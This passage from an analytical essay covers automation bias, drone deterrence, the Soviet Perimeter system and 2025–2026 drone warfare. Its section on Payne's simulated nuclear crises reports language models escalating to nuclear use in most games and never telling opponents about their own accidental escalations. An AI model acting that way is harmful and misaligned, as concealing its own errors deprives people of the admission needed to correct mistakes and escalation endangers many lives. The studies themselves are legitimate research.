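Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, since the advice was often right. The participants also did little better than guessing in the five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers when chance would have given them 2.5, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

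Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad, and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

| When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer | Cadets | Public |
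|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected a correct answer | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

These percentages include trials with both good and bad advice. When the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser, human or AI, as thoroughly tested.

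This is encouraging evidence that future officers need not defer blindly to software. It does not show that military training was the reason, because cadets differ from other students in many ways. They were also volunteers taking a survey, under no threat of attack. The test could not detect the opposite error, in which an operator misses a threat because the software raised no alarm.

The experiment also leaves out the organisation around the operator, which mattered a great deal in the Patriot case. A well-trained officer may still follow bad advice if the unit's procedure is to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this and think experiments with whole teams could test it.

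More accurate software can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer whose software has been right for years gets little practice questioning its output.

### Trusting too much and too little

Horowitz expects trust in military AI to go through three periods. At first, people expect too much of the new technology and fail to catch its mistakes. Accidents and disappointments then lead to what he calls a "trust gap", in which people trust the technology too little even though it has been improving. With enough experience, they reach calibration, meaning that their expectations match what the technology can do.

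Horowitz's example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War. Faster-loading rifles were already a mature technology, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, and their army probably fought worse as a result. In early warning, a trust gap could lead officers to ignore software that had correctly identified an alarm as false. He adds that a small gap might be useful, because a slightly suspicious officer is less likely to accept a false report of an attack.

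He presents the cycle as a simplified model and notes that some technologies never go through it. The West Point cadets accepted bad advice less often than the public did but were no more willing to take good advice, so whatever protects people against overtrust may not help those who trust too little. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two problems may need separate remedies.

Operators also need feedback to judge how far to trust the software. A radar operator who sees hundreds of aircraft a week soon learns which kinds the software gets wrong. An early-warning officer may spend a whole career without seeing a real attack, and never learn how the software would respond to one. Frequent updates make learning harder, because experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next.

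### When a rival sees an accident

Britain accepted the loss of the Tornado as a mistake because the United States was its ally. A rival would have more reason to suspect that the attack had been ordered. The best recent example of an accident between rivals is from March 2022, when India mistakenly fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, killing nobody. India took two days to admit the mistake, and Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. Ten armed drones arriving during a border crisis might look more like the start of a war than a single unarmed missile did in a calm period.

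Software makes such accidents harder to explain. Horowitz notes that it is difficult to show a rival that a software failure was an accident. A government could share the weapon's records, but these might reveal military secrets, and the rival would wonder whether somebody had altered them.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how AI models handle accidents and other pressures in a nuclear crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The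 player who took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Payne reports that at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because they include every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on his scale, including threats to destroy cities. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

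Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a nuclear warning, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the game would simulate an accident by replacing it with something one to three steps more aggressive. Only the model whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

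Opponents often had good reason to treat an accident as deliberate, though Payne compares this mistake to the common human error of explaining what others do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. When Claude took a middle- or high-level action, it went beyond its announced intention 60 to 70% of the time, nearly always on purpose, so an opponent that saw it do so again had little reason to suspect an accident. The models' failure to disclose their own accidents is more worrying, because only an admission could have corrected the mistake.

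Deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though many of those games ended sooner because one side won outright.

| GPT-5.2's results | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Typical highest action | Moving nuclear weapons forward | Threatening a strategic nuclear attack |

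Near the end of one game, in which the side holding more territory would win everything, GPT-5.2 described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but added that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Even under a deadline, it never chose all-out war. Its actions reached that level in two games only because accidents escalated what it had chosen, which was a final warning in one game and several limited strikes in the other.

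The games with a deadline also had different stories from those without one, as Payne acknowledges. In one deadline scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another included the statement that "all options must be considered". A fairer test would use the same story with and without a deadline. Real crises also seldom have a final turn after which the loser can do nothing more.

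The scoring also encouraged nuclear use. Threats to destroy cities earned their full value in territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a player that wanted full value for its threats had a reason to use one. The rules therefore explain part of the 95%, but not why the three models behaved so differently under them.

### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test published in August, produced far less nuclear use. It tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, varying the country each model was advising and sometimes adding sentences that raised the stakes. The researchers asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat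 or use of nuclear weapons.

Between 8 and 23% of each model's answers about escalation recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. No model recommended using them more than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2, the only model in both studies, also reacted less strongly to pressure in this study than in the other. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised its rate of recommending nuclear threats or use by about four percentage points.

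The 95% and 2% results are closer than they look, because the first counts whole games and the second counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions by the two players combined. If each decision had a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the more alarming stories and the way each player responded to the other's escalation.

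Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time, on average) than when advising the United States (10%). The difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

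The benchmark has its own weaknesses. Each question stood alone, so no opponent could respond, and the models had to pick from a list of answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and neither study shows how those would behave.

### Do these games predict what governments would do?

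History gives little support for using Payne's games to predict government decisions. Nuclear-armed rivals have had at least six serious crises or armed conflicts: over Cuba in 1962, on the Chinese-Soviet border in 1969, and between India and Pakistan in 1999, 2001–02, 2019 and 2025. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of them. If the chance of nuclear use had been 95% each time, the odds of avoiding it all six times would be about one in 64 million.

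However, the record is too short to show that governments are safe. Even if each crisis carried a 40% chance of nuclear use, six in a row would pass without it about 5% of the time. Payne suggests the record may also be misleading because we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use. That might be true of a war that killed everyone, but survivors would have known about a limited nuclear strike.

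Comparisons with people are another reason for caution about machine advice. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier wargame of a US-China conflict in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. In another study, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, whereas a leader's fear of nuclear war would presumably not depend on the language of the briefing.

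These tests are better evidence about the advice a government might get from a similar model. Every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence those decisions by summarising intelligence or drafting the options that officials discuss. If nuclear threats regularly appeared among those options, officials might come to see such threats as more normal.

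No one knows how much influence such advice would have. The West Point cadets seldom followed bad advice, but they were identifying aircraft and could check the advice against pictures. A president has no similar way to check whether a threat will make a rival back down. Because the model's answers are inconsistent, an official who already favours a nuclear threat could keep asking until it recommends one.

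## Whether drones and automation make threats believable

A threat can stop a rival only if the rival believes it. Drones let a government carry out a threat without risking a crew. That may make the threat more convincing, or it may suggest that the government does not care enough to risk anyone. Automation can carry out a threat without a leader's decision, so the rival can no longer hope that the leader will back down. Most of the evidence on both drones and automation comes from surveys and wargames, since governments seldom disclose what their automated weapons would do.

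### Cheap threats

A government that is bluffing can make the same threat as one that means it, so rivals look for actions that a bluffer would avoid, such as stationing thousands of soldiers where an attack would kill them. Political scientists call these actions costly signals. Sending a drone is a weak signal by this standard, because even a government that doesn't intend to fight can risk losing one.

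Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Cheap fights, credible threats* that low cost can make a threat more believable, because a government is more likely to do what it can do cheaply. In Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she says drones make threats more believable because they can sustain a long campaign, make precise punishment nearly certain, and change the relative costs of war. An opponent facing drones has less reason to hope that the other side's public will tire of casualties. Zegart also surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed.

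Both arguments can be right. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a government would fight over an island. A government that would fight sends a crewed warship 90% of the time, and a bluffer does so 20% of the time. When the warship appears, the rival should raise its estimate from 50% to about 82%. If the government instead sends an uncrewed boat, which a willing government would do 95% of the time and a bluffer 80%, the estimate should rise only to about 54%.

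But uncrewed boats also reduce what a government loses by fighting, so more governments would be willing to fight. If the rival for that reason starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that the government would fight, the uncrewed boat raises that estimate to about 83%. The signal is much weaker, but the threat ends up about as believable as before. The disagreement is therefore about how much drones increase a government's willingness to fight, which depends on the opponent.

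Zegart expects threats of drone strikes, which risk no pilots, to work against states and groups that have no armed drones, according to Stanford. Major powers have drones and missiles, so a government that attacks one without losing a pilot may still lose an airbase to retaliation. Harvard's Belfer Center expects American leaders to limit their use of autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, because the weapons could escalate the conflict and it is hard to predict what advanced AI models will do. If Chinese planners expect the same, they would not find an American threat to use those weapons very believable, however few Americans it put at risk.

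A threat also has to include a believable promise to stop if the opponent complies. Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarises an article in which Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto argue that armed drones are poorly suited to conveying such a promise in counterterrorism. Constant surveillance and low-risk strikes do heavy damage to a group but also make it harder to convey clear threats and assurances of restraint. States can negotiate through diplomats, which makes this easier. Still, the low cost that makes a drone strike believable also makes it easy to order another one after the opponent has given way.

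### Handing the decision to a machine

Nuclear threats have the opposite weakness. Carrying one out against a rival that can retaliate would be disastrous for both countries, so the rival may doubt that any leader would do it. Thomas Schelling suggested threatening to create a risk of disaster instead of threatening to cause one deliberately. He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, and the other may give in before somebody slips. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car, because the other driver can then see that he is the only one able to swerve.

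Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this reasoning to nuclear launch systems. A leader can already increase the risk of war by giving launch authority to junior commanders or putting missiles on high alert, but a person still has to decide to fire. An automated system would not factor in the damage from a nuclear war unless someone programmed it to, so switching one on could commit a leader more firmly to a threat.

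Suppose country B would gain 10 by defending an ally and lose 1,000 in a nuclear attack by country A. B should give way if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 1%. If A's leader makes the decision, B might put the chance at 0.1%, because A would also suffer terribly from the retaliation. If a machine makes the decision, B has enough reason to give way even if it sees only a 5% chance that the machine will fire as announced.

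If A also stands to gain 10 and lose 1,000, a 1% chance that the machine fires by mistake during the crisis cancels the gain. A therefore needs a machine that B fears but that A can trust almost completely, and no early-warning software has a record good enough to justify that trust.

The tactic also fails if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, if the other driver isn't looking, or if the other driver suspects there is a spare wheel. A's leaders would want to be able to turn the machine off, but if B knows they can, it has a reason to hold out until they do. Believing a threat doesn't guarantee restraint either. When Payne had Claude play against itself, each side had good reason to believe the other's threats, but the game still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

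### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built something close to this machine, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, and kept it secret. Its designers wanted it to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described how it worked, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it.

In a crisis, the general staff would switch the system on by sending part of the launch codes to a radio station. Equipment there would monitor for nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the general staff. If it detected both, it would send a launch order through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would launch automatically and fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting orders that would fire the nuclear missiles without help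 from local crews.

Accounts differ on how much people still had to do. Blair says that a small team at the radio station carried out certain mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous because it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who could presumably have refused to use it.

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union rehearsed Perimeter's launch sequence. A communications rocket relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which fired towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but they looked like an ordinary test. When the journalist Nicholas Thompson later told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about Perimeter, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready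 for Action?*.

*The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, Strangelove objects that a Soviet doomsday machine could not affect American leaders' decisions because they had never heard of it.

*The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that the Soviets kept Perimeter secret because they were secretive by habit, feared that the United States would find a way to disable it, and had built it partly "to deter themselves". Leaders who trusted Perimeter had less reason to launch their missiles on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow a real attack even if they did not survive it. This benefit required only that Soviet leaders believe in the system, so Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to fire first without adding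 force to Soviet threats.

Even if the Soviet Union had revealed Perimeter, American leaders could have doubted that it was active, since the general staff switched it on only in a crisis. A modern launch system would raise the same doubt, because a rival could not inspect its software.

### Asking the public and members of Parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz removed that doubt from their experiments by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. All participants first read a version in which he did not say what would happen if NATO ignored him.

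Participants then read one of two more explicit threats. In both, Putin promised to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In one version, he kept control of the launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In that version, intelligence agencies had also confirmed that Russia had switched the system on.

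Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. The first, in September 2023, had 800 members of the British public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. For this version they removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which made the two threats more alike and the test harder. In October 2024 they used the February wording with 117 members of Parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order.

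Making the threat explicit had a clear effect. In the first experiment, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%. The results for automation were less consistent.

| Automated threat compared with one under Putin's control | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
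|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO attacked | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (0.6 points) |
| Participants were less willing to defy Russia | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

The MPs thought an automated launch was about as likely as one that Putin ordered, at roughly 39% each, but they were less willing to risk the automated launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with. MPs may also have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down.

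Chance is another possible explanation. If automation made no difference to MPs, at least one of three unrelated questions would still show a statistically significant effect by the usual test about 14% of the time. On the full seven-point scale, the MPs' willingness to defy Russia changed by only 0.18 points.

The public's fear of accidents also complicates the case for automated threats. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO attacked and by about 13 points if it did not. A threat gives people a reason to comply by making defiance more dangerous than compliance, but automation seems to have made both more dangerous by about the same amount. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that fear of an accident may encourage the target to back down. That makes sense if backing down would end the crisis and lead Russia to switch the system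 off, but much less sense if the system would stay on anyway.

Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vague warning, they made the British public more willing to raise military spending significantly, see Russia as more threatening and give less support to nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not clearly increase any of these effects. Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask MPs about spending. They note that a threat could win a concession straight away, while the target's rearmament would take years to matter, so an impatient leader might accept the trade-off.

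These experiments are good evidence that the wording of a threat can change opinions in Britain, but weaker evidence of what a cabinet would do after days of argument and calls with allies, while Estonian cities were under attack. They also assume that the target believes the machine is switched on, and convincing the target of this is the hardest part of the tactic.

### When a rival shoots down a drone

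Threats short of nuclear war often depend on the forces a government puts in a rival's way. A patrol aircraft near a disputed border is partly a warning that attacking it will bring retaliation. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the warning is as strong when the aircraft has no crew.

He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as American military planners. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage fell on Katunia's side of the border. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

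None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. If the three teams that chose strikes had been picked at random from the seven, the chance of this split would have been one in 35. The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, sanctions and fighter escorts for later flights. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Two of the teams that lost a crew also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

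Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers using a similar scenario. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. This suggests that deaths are not the only reason officers treat attacks on crewed aircraft as more serious.

In real incidents too, states have responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American naval drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said that a pilot on board would have made "a big, big difference".

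The wargames had no opposing team, so Katunia could not shoot down another drone the next day. All the players were American, and none had to face voters. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones, especially if it has only a few. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Lin-Greenberg has since extended the research in a 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, which adds historical cases and surveys of experts and the public.

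His findings are reassuring about escalation but less so about deterrence. If a rival knows that the United States will not fight over a drone, it has less to fear from shooting one down. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that players who expected little retaliation were more inclined to attack drones.

### RAND's wargame with autonomous forces

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND similarly concluded in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Their wargame was set in a future where China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and all of them have AI and autonomous weapons. They also found, however, that allies may not see the replacement of crewed forces as a sign of a weaker promise to defend them.

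Players used the machines' settings to send messages. To show resolve, a player could give up some control by allowing the weapons more freedom to act. In a real crisis, the rival would have to learn of the new setting and believe it, a problem that Perimeter illustrates.

The machines' speed then led to escalation the players had not intended. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the fighting grew until people died, and that it was a different game after that. The designers had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another without anyone caring.

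RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game cannot show what the same players would have done without autonomous weapons. The game is more useful for identifying a possible problem than for estimating how often it would happen. Its results fit Lin-Greenberg's, in which whether teams chose strikes depended on whether anyone had died.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was the first large exchange of drones between two nuclear-armed states. It came after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir in April. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir using crewed aircraft and missiles, and Pakistan shot down some of the Indian jets. Both sides then did much of their fighting with drones. Pakistan said it had brought down 25 Harops, Israeli-made one-way attack drones, by the end of 8 May. India said Pakistan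 sent 300 to 400 drones against 36 places that night. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate these figures.

The drones did not keep the conflict from escalating. On 10 May, hours before the ceasefire, India hit Nur Khan and other Pakistani airbases with missiles, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases in return.

Drones may have delayed the missile strikes by giving India and Pakistan two days to retaliate without risking more pilots. But drones can also make a larger attack easier by damaging air defences. On 8 May India said it had hit Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. No one can know what would have happened without drones, but the case shows that two governments can use hundreds of them against each other and then move on to heavier weapons within days.

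### Drones over NATO countries

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, where Polish and Dutch fighters shot several down. Russia did not retaliate. Later that month, three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace, and NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* uses this contrast to introduce Lin-Greenberg's book. NATO's pilots were evidently more willing to fire at a drone than at an aircraft with a person inside.

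*Crime by Drone* (2025), by GI-TOC, a research group that studies organised crime, describes the flights into Poland as a test of NATO's reactions. If so, Russia learned that NATO would shoot down drones, but very little about whether it would shoot down a crewed bomber. Russia denied that it had planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent some drones off course. Polish leaders denied that it was an accident. A drone that may be lost is a poor way to send a threat, because the other side can't be sure anyone intended a threat. Drones also closed airports in Norway, Denmark and Belgium that autumn, and it was unclear at the time who had launched them.

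The difference between the two cases probably has more to do with the circumstances than with the drones themselves. India and Pakistan were already fighting over a massacre and had used crewed jets. Russia and NATO were not at war, and the drones over Poland killed nobody.

### A lower step that governments take more often

Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". He illustrates the lack of a lower rung with a case from 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. The affair wrecked a summit between President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, because both governments could have kept quiet about the shootdown.

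He also warns of a "moral hazard", in which leaders take more military risks because drones make those risks seem small. The Center for a New American Security ran a survey experiment on this question in 2016 and described it in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017). Almost 70% of those surveyed were willing to send drones into contested territory, and support was higher for sending drones than crewed aircraft, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*.

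Drones therefore seem to give states a less dangerous way to act and to make acting more tempting. Whether this makes war more or less likely depends on which effect is larger. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, and each has a 1% chance of leading to serious fighting. The chance that at least one does so that year is a little under 10%. If drones reduce the danger of each incident to 0.1% but increase the number of incidents to 100, the yearly chance is almost the same. With 300 incidents, it rises to about 26%.

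No one has measured these rates for major powers. The wargames and the incidents of 2015 and 2019 suggest that losing a drone is much less dangerous than losing a crewed aircraft. The flights over Poland suggest that incidents can multiply quickly, because a country can send 20 drones in one night across a border where it would hesitate to send 20 pilots.

Lin-Greenberg's seven wargames and his survey of officers do not test how a country responds when a drone kills its people. Such deaths would remove the main reason for restraint. A government that pilots its drones can try to keep a probing flight harmless, but it cannot be sure that nobody will die if the drones choose their own targets after losing their radio link, as Russia's appear to do over Kyiv.

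## Whether massed autonomous weapons prevent attack

Deterrence by denial only requires the attacker to expect to lose, while a threat of retaliation depends on whether the attacker thinks the defender would dare to carry it out.

Most of the evidence from Ukraine and Iran is about cheap drones in general, not only those that choose their own targets. Autonomy matters here mainly because it lets a defender use thousands of drones without a pilot or a radio link for each.

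### Cheap weapons for both sides

*Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) makes the fullest case for denial. An invader has to move troops and supplies through places where the defender can see them. Tens of thousands of drones could attack them there, and losing some would matter little because the rest could be anywhere, including in the back of ordinary-looking pickup trucks. Drones would also let the defender save its few expensive missiles for the most important targets.

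But an attacker can buy the same weapons and choose when and where to use them. It can send a thousand drones at three airbases in one night, use up the defender's interceptors and follow with missiles. ORF Middle East, a research institute, describes how Shahed drones in mixed attacks clutter radar screens and draw fire from air-defence crews, which clears a path for the ballistic missiles behind them. Drones can also support a surprise attack, as Ukraine showed when it launched them from lorries beside Russia's bomber bases. A government can prepare such an attack without massing tanks at the border, which would alert the defender.

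### The arithmetic of saturation

Saturation means sending more weapons than the defender can stop. Suppose 100 drones attack an airbase with 60 interceptors. The defender fires each interceptor at a different drone, with an 80% chance of destroying it. On average, the defender stops 48 drones and 52 get through, 12 because the interceptors fired at them fail and 40 because there are no interceptors left to fire at them.

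If the attacker sends 200 drones instead, 152 get through. Doubling the attack nearly triples the number of hits because the crew has no interceptors left for the extra drones. Each extra drone adds an average of 0.2 hits while the crew still has interceptors, and one hit after they run out.

A defender with too few interceptors therefore gains more from adding interceptors than from improving them. Perfect interceptors would stop 60 of the 100 drones, while adding 40 of the existing kind would raise the number stopped to 80.

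Decoys make the shortage worse. They made up 38% of the drones Russia launched in December 2025, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. At that share, if the crew at the airbase can't recognise decoys, it wastes about 23 of its 60 interceptors on them. About 32 armed drones get through, compared with 52 if every drone were armed, but the attacker pays for 38 fewer warheads.

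### Who loses the cost exchange

The cost exchange compares what a defender spends to destroy a weapon with what the attacker spent on it. ORF Middle East puts a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor missile at around $4 million. Interceptor drones are far cheaper. DroneXL (2026) reports that the Ukrainian Octopus and Sting cost roughly $2,500 each and have a hit rate of 80 to 90% against Shaheds. The Sting's makers told Fox News that they could produce one for as little as $1,400. Pettyjohn and Campbell put the cost of another model, the Surveyor, at $15,000.

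The cost of destroying one drone is the interceptor's price divided by its chance of a hit. The table uses assumed values of 80% for all three interceptors' chance of a hit and $35,000 for the price of a Shahed.

| Interceptor | Price | Cost per drone destroyed | Compared with the Shahed's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $5 million | About 140 times as much |
| Surveyor drone | $15,000 | $18,750 | About half |
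| Octopus or Sting drone | $2,500 | $3,125 | About a eleventh |

The defender spends more than the attacker if an interceptor costs more than $28,000, or 80% of the Shahed's price. Even at DroneXL's low estimate of $1 million for a Patriot missile, the defender would spend about 36 times as much as the attacker.

A defender can be right to fire a Patriot missile at a much cheaper drone if the drone would otherwise do more than $5 million of damage. ORF Middle East cites reports that drones costing about $30,000 each disabled an American radar that can cost more than $1 billion. Supply often limits defenders more than money does, since a Patriot missile can take more than two years to build, while Iran can make over 200 Shahed drones a month.

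Ukraine has responded by using the cheapest weapon that works against each target. The Institute for the Study of War's *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* describes mobile teams that shoot down drones with shotguns and rifles, leaving the scarcest interceptors for the hardest targets. Cheap interceptors must be fast enough to catch the drone, and they need trained crews and radar to direct them, which the table leaves out.

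### Ukraine's air defences in 2026

Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that Ukraine's interceptor drones flew nearly 55% more missions in March this year than in February. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May, but its attacks then declined noticeably. They conclude that Ukraine had gained the upper hand, though Russia may also have launched fewer drones because it was switching to jets.

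Russia's use of jet-powered drones rose from about 350 in June to 2,730 in September. These drones were too fast for some of the interceptor drones Ukraine had built to stop Shaheds, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year*.

| Period | Type of drone | Launched | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | All | 5,131 | 81% |
| September 2026 | Jet-powered | 2,730 | 55% |
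| 22–28 November 2026 | Jet-powered | 1,126 | 77% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Others, including decoys | About 785 | 91% |
| November 2026 | All | 6,421 | 82% |

The weekly figures come from Ukraine's General Staff, as reported in h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The November total, which covers night attacks, comes from Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026). *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that on 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's new commander-in-chief, said his forces were stopping at least 80% of jet-powered drones and 95 to 100% of ordinary Shaheds.

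Ukraine's defences adapted quickly to jet-powered drones, raising the interception rate for them from 55% to about 80% in roughly three months. But the overall interception rate in November was almost the same as a year earlier, and Russia was launching more drones. About 1,140 got through in November 2026, compared with 987 in December 2025. In the last full week of November, 255 jet-powered drones and roughly 70 others got through, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). The gap may be slightly smaller, because the figure for other drones counts those that Ukraine jammed as stopped.

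When the interception rate is high, even a small drop greatly increases the number of drones that get through. A fall from 95% to 90%, for example, doubles that number.

Russia's jet-powered drones have also pushed Ukraine back towards expensive defences. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters account for 40% of the jet-powered drones Ukraine shoots down, and that missiles for its fighters are in short supply. These missiles typically cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Faster interceptor drones could make defence cheaper again, but President Zelensky says Russian documents show a plan to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

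### Denial on the ground

Russia's army has done much worse than its drones. It captured more than 5,600 square kilometres in 2025, or 0.94% of Ukraine (Moscow Times, 2026). Drapatyi puts its 2026 gains at about 1,700 square kilometres, while Russia claims 6,500 (Vivdych, 2026).

The Institute for the Study of War, which doesn't work for either army, also found a sharp slowdown in Russia's advance. Its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 8, 2026* (2026) estimates that Russia gained a net 2,404 square kilometres between 20 May and 20 November 2025 but lost a net 195 between 8 March and 8 September 2026. Russia gained 361 square kilometres in the later period if the count includes areas its soldiers had only infiltrated.

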